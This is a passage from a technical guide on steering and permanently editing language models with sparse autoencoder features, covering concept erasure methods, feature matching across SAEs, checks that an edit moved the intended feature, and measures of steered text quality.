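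These measurements concern how well the SAE detects features in the model's activations. A nudge doesn't use the SAE's detector, so compression may degrade it less than a clamp or a conditional edit, which both depend on the feature's activation.

### Putting a nudge or clamp in the weights

A nudge with the same strength on every token is easy to make permanent. Suppose r is the residual stream before a layer's MLP, a is the vector of neuron activations in the MLP, and the MLP adds W_out a + b_out to the stream. The nudge then gives:

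h' = r + W_out a + b_out + αd

h' = r + W_out a + (b_out + αd)

Replacing the bias b_out with b_out + αd has the same effect as the nudge. Many recent models have no bias in this position, so a developer would have to add one. If the model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, the new bias must come after that step. The effects also differ if the original nudge skipped the prompt or special tokens, because a bias applies to every token.

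A clamp can't become a bias because the size of its change depends on the input. In the earlier two-feature example, clamping f to 8 adds 5 units on one token and subtracts 2 on another, and no constant can do both. For an SAE with ReLU, where w is the feature's detector and b its offset, the clamp is:

h' = h + αd − ReLU(w · h + b)d

The last term has the form of a single neuron that reads the activation along w and writes along −d. A developer could therefore build the clamp into a model by adding that neuron and a bias of αd after the layer. With TopK, one neuron isn't enough, because whether a feature is active also depends on all the other features' scores.

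### Removing a concept from the weights

Researchers have mostly used permanent SAE edits to remove knowledge. An edit at run time offers little protection here, since anyone with a copy of the model can turn it off.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, developed a method called PISCES that edits the MLPs directly. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, scaled by how active the neurons are:

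MLP output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

PISCES starts with the tokens that each SAE feature promotes, and a person checks the features that seem to match the concept. The method then passes each neuron's vector vᵢ through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation. If a vector strongly activates a chosen feature, PISCES sets that feature to a negative value, decodes the result, and replaces the original vector with it. The edited vector affects the residual stream only when its neuron is active, so its effect depends on the input, unlike that of an added bias.

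The researchers removed 11 concepts, including baseball, golf and Harry Potter, from two chat models. They compared PISCES with two fine-tuning methods, ELM and RMU (described earlier). The table gives each edited model's scores as a percentage of the original model's. For the last column, they trained the edited models on text about the removed concept that didn't contain the test answers.

| Model and method | Concept questions | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept questions after retraining |
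|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B: ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |

PISCES removed most of the models' ability to answer questions about the concept, but it also reduced their accuracy on similar topics by 12–16%. On Llama, it was barely better than RMU except in the retraining test, where it had a clear advantage. Even so, retraining brought accuracy on the concept back to more than half its original level, so a lot of the knowledge had either survived the edit or was easy to recover.

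PISCES worked best for concepts that the SAE represents with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. MMLU scores tended to fall more for concepts that required editing more features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this is because the SAE reconstructs each edited vector imperfectly and the errors accumulate. To limit these errors, they edit only the vectors that strongly activate the chosen features.

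*CRISP* uses LoRA fine-tuning instead, which lowers the chosen features' activations on unwanted text while keeping the model's activations on harmless text close to the original. A third part of the training loss protects fluency, using 20 sentences about the subject written by Claude. These are the results for hazardous biology, with accuracy in percent and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Model and method | Hazardous questions | Harmless biology | MMLU | Fluency |
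|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: unedited | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B: unedited | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B: CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP brought accuracy on hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, with little loss elsewhere in biology. The main drawback was reduced fluency on related subjects, with a 38% drop on Llama. The paper does not establish whether someone could recover the knowledge.

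Two of the features CRISP selected in Gemma had descriptions about flowers and financial crises, but the first was also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. A search of the descriptions would have missed both features, and a user reviewing the edit set by its descriptions would probably have deleted them as mistakes.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later found a smaller difference between these methods. It removed eight concepts and tested the models with open-ended questions. On Gemma, accuracy on the removed concepts was 2.5 with CRISP, 6.5 with PISCES and 8.2 with RMU. On Llama, all three scored between 4.8 and 5.5.

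Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used SAE features to make permanent edits to image classifiers. The method scales the weights of the final layer according to how much the chosen feature contributes to each coordinate j of the activation:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 ± α|dⱼ|)

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero but barely affected the other nine classes. A feature for towers was less specific. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall and narrow, and slightly better at recognising chainsaws. The same formula would be riskier in a language model, where thousands of features share each coordinate.

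### Why feature numbers don't carry over to another SAE

The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary. Swapping two rows of the encoder, along with their offsets and the matching columns of the decoder, exchanges the two features' numbers but doesn't change the SAE's reconstructions. Feature 31,164,353 represents the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's SAEs, but that number has no such meaning in any other SAE. Another SAE might not contain an equivalent feature.

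Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often a feature in one SAE has an equivalent in another. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by detector and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

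By this measure, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good descriptions. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its nearest partner was a vague feature for characters inside longer words. A user who can't find a suitable feature in one SAE might therefore find one in another SAE trained on the same model.

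The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so two SAEs can have similar benchmark scores but very different feature catalogues.

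Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs of equal size trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% for a standard statistical method that also finds directions in data.

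The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The 70% figure measures how often a small SAE's features reappear in larger ones, and small SAEs mostly contain common features. The 26–59% for SAEs of equal size is close to the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, although Peng and colleagues changed the data and didn't require the detectors to match. Both sets of results fit a stable core of common features and a less stable remainder. However, Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched features were active more often than the shared ones, so frequency isn't a reliable guide to stability. It is unclear how far results from embedding models apply to the token activations that users steer.

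To move an edit set to another SAE for the same model and layer, a user should compare the decoder directions and accept only close matches. A nudge doesn't need a match, because its saved direction works without any SAE. In addition to the saved direction, a clamp needs the original detector and its threshold.

Moving an edit to a different model requires a translation between their activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such translations between models of different sizes and used them to transfer whole SAEs. If the translation is Ah + c, a nudge becomes:

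A(h + αd) + c = (Ah + c) + αAd

The translated edit adds αAd, so the direction to save for the new model is Ad. Its length may differ from that of d, and the new model may respond differently to a change of the same size, so the strength α needs tuning again.

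## Checking that the intended feature moved

A program can load the wrong SAE, count layers from a different starting point, or combine two edits that partly cancel. These errors may not be visible in the model's replies, because an edit that was never applied looks much like one that was applied but had no effect. Checks on the activations can distinguish these cases, and most need only a few runs.

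### Confirming the target

A feature number has meaning only within one SAE, which belongs to one layer of one model. According to the *Usage Guide* for SAELens, an open-source library that runs SAEs, each SAE the library loads comes with a record of the model's name, the point where the SAE reads activations, and the length of text used. The exact point matters because libraries name layers differently. In Duan's experiments, for example, the GPT-2 edit applies to the residual stream *before* layer 8, which is the same vector as the stream after layer 7, while the Llama edit applies *after* layer 16.

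The way a program loads the model can also make its activations differ from those the SAE was trained on. SAELens warns that the default loading function in TransformerLens, a library it builds on, processes the model in a way that changes its activations, while most SAEs were trained on the raw ones. This processing is meant to preserve the model's predictions, so its replies would look normal. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the library's newer loader keeps the original weights by default.

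A good way to check that everything is in the right place is to run one of the feature's recorded examples and see whether the feature is active on the same tokens, at about the same values. This is a better test than matching names, which can agree even when something is misplaced. It can also reveal a shift of one position, which happens easily if one program adds a marker at the start of the text and another doesn't.

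The next test is an edit of zero size, which should leave the output unchanged. For a nudge, the strength is set to 0. For a clamp, the feature is set to the value it already has on each token, since clamping it to 0 would ablate it. A zero nudge adds nothing whichever feature the program has selected, so it can't confirm that the program selected the right one. The test is more useful for edits that pass through the SAE, because it shows whether the program adds the reconstruction error back.

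SAELens has a setting that restores this error, but one example in its guide ablates the ten most active features and passes on only the reconstruction. Running that code with the number of ablated features set to zero would still change the model's output. The test might also have explained Farhang and colleagues' puzzling baseline with an unedited SAE.

A value can count as unchanged even if rounding shifts it slightly. Mixtral, an example from TransformerLens, sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny error can change which ones it uses. At half precision, the differences between the TransformerLens version's output scores and the standard version's had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Repeating the test at higher precision helps distinguish rounding error from a real fault.

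### Reading the edit back

To see what an edit did, the user runs the edited activation h' through the SAE's encoder and compares every feature with its value before the edit. Reading the overwritten feature values isn't enough, because they are just the numbers the user set.

The weights predict much of the result. If w_enc,j is the detector of feature j and b_j is its offset, its raw score before and after a nudge is:

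s_j = w_enc,j · h + b_j

s'_j = w_enc,j · (h + αd_f) + b_j

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change:

s'_j − s_j = α(w_enc,j · d_f)

For a clamp, the size of the change, α − z_f, takes the place of α. In the two-feature example, h = (3, 1), and clamping f from 3 to 8 adds 5 units of d_f. The dot product of g's detector and d_f is 0.6, so g rises by 5 × 0.6 = 3, from 2.6 to 5.6, even though the clamp targeted only f.

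A nudge changes each feature's raw score by an amount that doesn't depend on h, so multiplying W_enc by d_f predicts the change for every feature before the model runs. The features with the largest products are the ones the edit is most likely to disturb. These products also help explain the effect that *Look Before You Steer* proposes, in which boosting a feature in a crowded region also boosts its neighbours.

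Editing g as well can increase it even when the user is trying to remove it. In the earlier example, clamping f to 8 and g to 0 produced the activation (6.44, −1.08). Running this through the encoder gives 6.44 for f and 3.0 for g, so f falls short of its target and g ends up higher than its original 2.6. This happens because the change for each clamp is calculated from the original activation, without accounting for the other clamp.

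To raise f to 8 and keep g at 2.6, an edit would have to account for the overlap between d_f and d_g by adding about 7.81 units of d_f and subtracting 4.69 units of d_g. This would move the activation to (8, −2.75), a distance of 6.25 units instead of the original clamp's 5. A real SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so an edit generally can't change one feature's raw score while keeping all the others fixed.

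Even a single edit may not read back at the value set:

- The detector and decoder direction may not match. If w_enc,f · d_f is 0.8, adding 5 units of the direction raises the feature's raw score by only 4.
- The feature may remain below its threshold. With JumpReLU, a nudge that raises a raw score from −4 to 1 has no visible effect if the threshold is 2.
- With TopK, features compete for a fixed number of places. A boosted feature can push out another whose raw score hasn't changed.
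- None of these SAEs reports negative activations, so clamps to 0 and −20 may both read back as zero. Comparing raw scores shows the difference.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why running only the added vector through the encoder fails. They made a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Its most active feature had a value of 95.04. A vector of zeros gave the same feature a value of 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same for both vectors. The encoder's offsets are suited to normal activations, which all contain components that a steering vector lacks, and making the vector longer doesn't restore them.

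Mayne and colleagues also found that pushing against one feature can make another appear active, a problem that can affect edited activations. Their vector pushed against feature 14004, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 3517, so the SAE showed a positive activation of 3517 even though it was rarely active on the original prompts. A user who suppresses one feature and sees an unrelated one appear can check whether the two point in nearly opposite directions.

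### Later layers

Reading back at the edited layer shows what the edit put into the model. It doesn't show what the model did with it. For that, Duan used a second SAE a few layers further on. For small edits, the change in a later feature j is approximately:

Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h) · d_f

Here φ_j(h) is the later feature's activation as a function of h, the activation at the edited layer. Its gradient, ∇φ_j(h), replaces the detector in the earlier formula. Unlike the detector, the gradient changes with h, so the same nudge can affect later features differently in different texts.

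Duan nudged 300 features in each of four models by a strength of 1 at the last token and measured side effects in two ways. Collateral is the number of features in a fixed group of common later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the model's output scores. Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in output scores on each text and the average change over all texts. It would be 1 if the edit always pushed the output along the same line.

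Duan then used properties measured before any edit to predict which features would have clean effects and which would have messy ones, and tested new features on new texts:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
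| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability for Gemma and Llama, and in collateral for Pythia, aren't statistically significant. The prediction was most useful for collateral in Llama, where the features predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less. The low stability in the two larger models, even for the better features, matters more for checking an edit, because it means that the effect measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the effect on another. However, these nudges were smaller than those in most steering work, and stronger ones may behave differently.

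A later SAE may also detect the added vector, since information in the residual stream tends to persist. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested how long an edit depends on that vector by adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, seven each in a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it was done late in the network. The earliest layers at which much of the effect survived subtraction were 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. Subtracting αd_f from the later activation before encoding it would therefore help separate the model's response from the added vector.

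Later layers may also undo part of an edit. *MoRFI* (2026) used SAE features to reverse a shift between two fine-tuned versions of a model. The best edits pushed features well past their levels in the version being recovered. The paper suggests that later layers may correct imprecise edits, which would explain why such large changes still worked.

A matching feature description in a later layer is weak evidence that the same concept is represented there. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that SAEs are trained separately on each layer, so two features with identical descriptions may not represent the same thing. It is safer to look at everything that changed than to search the later SAE for the original description.

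### Later tokens

An edit can succeed at one token but fail over the whole text. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, notes that the model can attend to the same information at several tokens. If an ablation removes a behaviour at one position, the model may recover it from another, and the feature would then read as zero at the edited token even though the behaviour continued.

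The effect of an edit may also change partway through a response, so checking only the first sentence can miss the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) boosted an SAE feature at every token to push models off topic. At intermediate strengths, the models sometimes corrected themselves partway through, while the feature was still being boosted.

For these readings, the edited and unedited models should first process the same fixed text. Otherwise the comparison mixes the direct effect of the edit with the effect of different words. Goodfire's retired service made this fairly easy because its function for reading every feature on every token accepted either a base model or a variant. After that comparison, the user can let both models write freely and compare the features of the new text, which measures something closer to what the user asked for.

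Researchers less often test explicitly whether an edit leaves other properties unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such test outside language models. Researchers edited the features of abnormal clinical recordings to make them look normal, then used classifiers trained on unedited data to measure both the target property and others that should have stayed the same. A similar test for formal prose could check whether an edit also changed the topic or the language.

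### SAE-Targeted Steering

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, turned the comparison of generated texts into a way to design edits. For each steering vector, they had Gemma 2 2B write short texts with and without it. They ran both sets of texts back through the model and calculated the average difference in every feature's activation:

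y = mean activations on steered texts − mean activations on ordinary texts

This measures features in what the model wrote, so its results can differ greatly from those of reading back the edited activation. In one hand-picked example, the edited feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Boosting it made the model write the digits of years. The edited feature wasn't among the ten that changed most, which included features for the number two and the last digit of a year. The largest change, more than three times the next, was in a feature with no clear pattern that is active on 45% of tokens. Ranking changes by raw size can therefore put common, uninformative features at the top.

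Chalnev and colleagues measured y for 50,000 steering vectors and used the results to train the effect approximator that FGAA later adopted, ŷ = xM + b. FGAA's formula targets a set of features. The original method, SAE-TS, targets a single feature j:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖

M_j is the column of M for that feature, and λ is 1 in all their experiments. They then scale s to length 1. As in FGAA, the second term corrects for changes that the approximator predicts for every edit.

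This formula has no explicit penalty for changing other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think the training data penalises such changes indirectly. They scaled the training vectors so that each increased the model's prediction error by the same amount. A vector that disturbed many features reached that amount at a low strength, so its effect on any one feature looked small. The approximator would therefore tend to favour directions that move the target feature without disturbing much else.

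They compared SAE-TS with other methods on nine topics and attitudes, using the kind of test and score that Soo and colleagues later used for FGAA. The table gives each method's score at its best strength:

| Method | Average of nine goals | London | French | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activations | 0.123 | 0.009 | 0.332 | 0.129 |
| One SAE feature | 0.128 | 0.007 | 0.059 | 0.279 |
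| Exact solution (pseudoinverse) | 0.111 | 0.050 | 0.197 | 0.068 |
| SAE-TS | 0.368 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.275 |

SAE-TS beat the first two methods on seven of the nine goals, and on eight of the nine in Gemma 2 9B. The pseudoinverse method solves the approximator's equations for a vector that moves only the target, much like the calculation that held g at 2.6. It did worse than SAE-TS on every goal.

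These scores measure only the text, so they don't directly show that SAE-TS moved fewer unwanted features. Part of the gain may come from the second term. Steering with that term alone raised the coherence score and filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect the judge model may just give such text higher scores.

A more recent method, from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, has the same aim as SAE-TS but doesn't use an SAE. It looks for an edited activation x that has a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction and minimises:

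damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Both x and h have length 1, and the method restores the original length afterwards. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so a change adds more to the measured damage along directions that the model uses heavily. Nguyen and colleagues considered building Σ from SAE features, but that would require an SAE for every layer of interest and would ignore features that tend to be active together. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlation between damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. Stronger edits would probably both increase damage and reduce accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that the measure can identify the better of two equally strong edits.

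### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that looking for important features by ablating them and measuring the harm to the model's predictions can select the wrong ones almost every time. Language models produce extremely large values in a few activation coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first, and these values help control where attention goes. In the middle layers of most of the models they tested, over 90% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction.

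An SAE has to reconstruct that direction, but it can do so in many ways. If the large component is (12, 0), one feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 12 can reconstruct it. So can two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 10, because their vertical parts cancel. Ablating the first of these two features leaves (6, −8), whose large vertical part is no longer cancelled. The resulting damage to the model's predictions makes the ablated feature look important.

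TopK training doesn't favor the single feature. An L1 penalty does, because the activations then add up to 12 instead of 20, and ReLU SAEs trained with this penalty largely avoided the problem. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most damaging features in a TopK SAE had no match in another SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan tried two corrections. One keeps the SAE but excludes features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which removed fewer than 4% of the active features in each model. The other removes the dominant component before training a new SAE and adds it back after reconstruction.

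They then tested whether better rankings led to better edits, using sentences in which the verb should be "is" or "are". An invented example is "The key near the cabinet". A donor sentence changes the subject ("The keys near the cabinet"), so the verb should change. A control sentence changes only the other noun ("The key near the cabinets"), so the verb should stay the same. The edit copies the values of five chosen features, the set J, from the donor:

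h' = h + λ Σ_{j∈J} [z_j(donor) − z_j(original)]d_j

An edit succeeds only if copying from the donor changes the model's preferred verb and copying from the control doesn't. Delisle and Tan chose the five features from the top 50 of each ranking and tested them on new sentence templates. The first three columns of results use λ = 1, which copies the donor's values exactly:

| Model | Uncorrected ranking | Aligned features excluded | SAE retrained | Aligned features excluded, λ = 2 |
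|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 78.7% |

Excluding the misleading features worked about as well as retraining, so the original SAEs already contained useful features, which the misleading ones had outranked. Excluding them made no difference in Gemma, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. It didn't help in Pythia-160M either, and success in Qwen remained rare unless the change was doubled. Delisle and Tan trained these fairly small SAEs themselves, so the success rates may not carry over to public ones.

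The dominant direction can also make a poor SAE look accurate. Their SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Among public SAEs, they found that leaving out the dominant direction barely changed the unexplained share of variance for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope but roughly doubled it for Gemma Scope 2.

### A checklist

1. Confirm the model, layer, SAE version and feature number, and load the model with its original weights.
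2. Run a recorded example and check that the feature is active on the expected tokens.
3. Make an edit of zero with the same code, and check that the output scores match to within rounding error.
4. Apply the real edit, encode the edited activation, and compare the target's change in raw score with α(w_enc,f · d_f).
5. List the other features that changed most over several prompts, and set aside any that mainly rebuild the dominant direction.
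6. Repeat the comparison at a later layer and on later tokens, first with fixed text and then with text the model writes.
7. If the request allows it, copy the feature's value from a donor and a control, and check that only the donor changes the output.

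## Checking that the feature does what its description says

Even when an edit sets a feature to exactly the activation the user chose, the model may not show the behaviour in the feature's description. Testing only one edit at one strength can also make a wrong description appear correct.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, whose Qwen feature for AI disclaimers appeared earlier, run the most thorough tests of whether a feature does what its description says. They use a steering grid to compare three kinds of edit, each at different strengths. The edits change the feature alone, several features together, or random directions that distort the activation by a similar amount. Researchers who check a description with a single edit test only one of these combinations of edit and strength.

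They ran the grid on three chat models and nudged the features at every token:

| Model | Layer | Typical activation length | Usual range of strengths | Largest strength as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1,577 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 772 | −400 to 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 35 | −10 to 10 | 0.29 |

The lengths are averages over the prompt. Activations are typically shorter on the tokens that Qwen generates, about 840, so a strength of 1,000 adds a vector longer than the activation itself. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on the base models, and only the Llama SAE was trained on the chat model it edits. The prompts included open questions, questions about the model's identity, and three practical tasks: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre.

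### A range of strengths

As steering gets stronger, behaviour tends to follow an S-shaped curve, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). The paper explains the curve with a model in which strength has a linear effect on the log odds of the behaviour:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bα

Here p is the probability of the behaviour, a is its log odds without steering, and b is how effective the direction is. If a is 0 and b is 1, strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. If a feature does what its description says, the behaviour should therefore become more common as strength increases, then level off. If the behaviour becomes rarer again at high strength, either the text has become incoherent or the feature has started doing something else.

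Three of the Qwen features illustrate these possibilities. The first two rows give the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary, and the third gives the share with an AI disclaimer:

| Description | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| AI self-disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

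The first feature behaves roughly as the curve predicts, which shows that it has a steady effect. This doesn't show that its description is right, because the test counted philosophical words, not mentions of art. The second feature's collapse at 1,000 is a breakdown in the replies, 88.9% of which were loops or gibberish.

Suppressing the disclaimer feature makes disclaimers rarer, as its description predicts, but amplifying it strongly replaces them with a contemplative voice. This second effect would not appear in a test that only suppressed the feature. At a strength of 500, the model answered "Are you sentient?" by calling itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

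Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the description covers only one part of the feature's range. A simpler explanation is that the description was wrong from the start. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the four unedited replies on which the feature was most active and asked it for a new description. In two independent runs, it described the feature as introspective reflection and didn't mention disclaimers, although half of those replies opened with one. If the feature does represent introspective reflection, boosting it would be expected to make a model contemplative. Testing a range of strengths exposed the problem under either explanation.

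A similar feature in Gemma had a different side effect. Suppressing it by 200 made the model speak as "we" in all 36 replies, up from 5.6% without the edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as a cleaner switch from one voice to another, because the text stayed coherent. But 61.1% of the replies still contained a disclaimer as well as "we". This was down from 97.2%, so the description was partly right, but it didn't mention the change of voice.

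It isn't known how common such surprises are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance, generating 12,000 replies. The rule flagged one feature, whose boosted replies were strings of words separated by commas, and missed the disclaimer feature. At strengths high enough to change Qwen's style, the text was usually already repeating itself, so the search was unlikely to find a coherent switch.

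Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) had already described a usable range of strengths. It tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, at steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU changed little between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. The boundary is approximate, since Anthropic tested only nine factors and estimated accuracy from ten noisy samples per question.

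*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example from each side of the boundary. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model gave several endings that used "he" or "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it used "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

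### One vector for four tasks

Dependence on strength can be much more extreme. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to train a single steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

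Neither result fits the linear representation hypothesis, under which concepts add and scale like directions. Hewitt concludes that researchers should stop relying on the hypothesis and put more effort into evaluating what an edit does.

The implications for SAE features are less clear. Hewitt trained vectors to behave this way, which shows that such directions exist but not that ordinary SAE decoder directions resemble them. Nothing in SAE training favours a direction with four unrelated effects. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that there is no reason to consider SAE directions more natural than trained ones, which also tend to steer better. That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats SAE features as the model's true concepts, but it doesn't measure how SAE features behave.

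Other evidence suggests that trained steering vectors and SAE features may be quite different. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used an SAE to decompose steering vectors that four methods produced for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The concept's own features were among the top 20 features in the decomposition at most 0.4% of the time. Mayne and colleagues found that SAE decompositions of steering vectors can be misleading, so the true overlap may be higher. But if the two kinds of direction have little in common, a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

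The Qwen disclaimer feature is closer to direct evidence about SAE features, but it shows two effects rather than four. Both results support testing an edit at the strength the user will apply.

### Measures of text quality

A new behaviour at high strength is weak evidence for a feature's description if the text has also become incoherent or repetitive, and common checks can miss this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's initial detector flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. It flagged none of the 96 replies produced with the Qwen disclaimer feature at strength 500, although many kept returning to phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of". This kind of repetition meets none of the three conditions.

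They therefore added a measure based on the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, for a ratio of 0.8. The diversity ratio compares edited replies with unedited ones on the same prompts:

diversity ratio = mean type-token ratio with the edit / mean type-token ratio without it

They also counted a reply as intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and had a type-token ratio of at least 0.60. The results show how much the original detector missed:

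| Edit | Strength | Flagged by the detector | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: disclaimer feature | 500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen: three features together, practical tasks | 500 | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Gemma: disclaimer feature | −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Llama: AI capabilities feature, practical tasks | 10 | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

Only 12 of the 96 contemplative Qwen replies were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. Steering can work without this damage. In Llama, it put the feature's vocabulary into 50–80% of the replies about soup, engines and tyres, and the text was slightly more varied than before.

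However, the diversity ratio can't replace the detector. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together by 1,000, diversity stayed at 0.95 of normal, but the detector flagged 30.6% of replies. Type-token ratios also fall as texts get longer, so the two sets of replies should be similar in length.

Perplexity is a common alternative, but it gives repetitive text good scores because repeated text is easy to predict. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), steering Qwen3-1.7B towards formality eventually made it repeat "singular and singularly singular". The perplexity of this text was only 1.15 times the normal level, or 1.13 times when measured with Llama 3.1 8B. At a lower steering strength, perplexity was 28% below normal.

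Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the same problem with a related measure, the average loss per token under the unedited model. The loss was 1.3 times normal for the comma-separated junk and 6.8 times normal for the contemplative voice. They had set a cut-off of twice the normal loss in advance, so the junk passed and the change of voice failed.

Perplexity is more useful for testing how well the steered model predicts existing text than for scoring the text it writes, because the model can't improve its score by repeating itself. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post, recommends running this test on high-quality text. But the score measures only damage to the model's predictions, so a user still has to check the replies.

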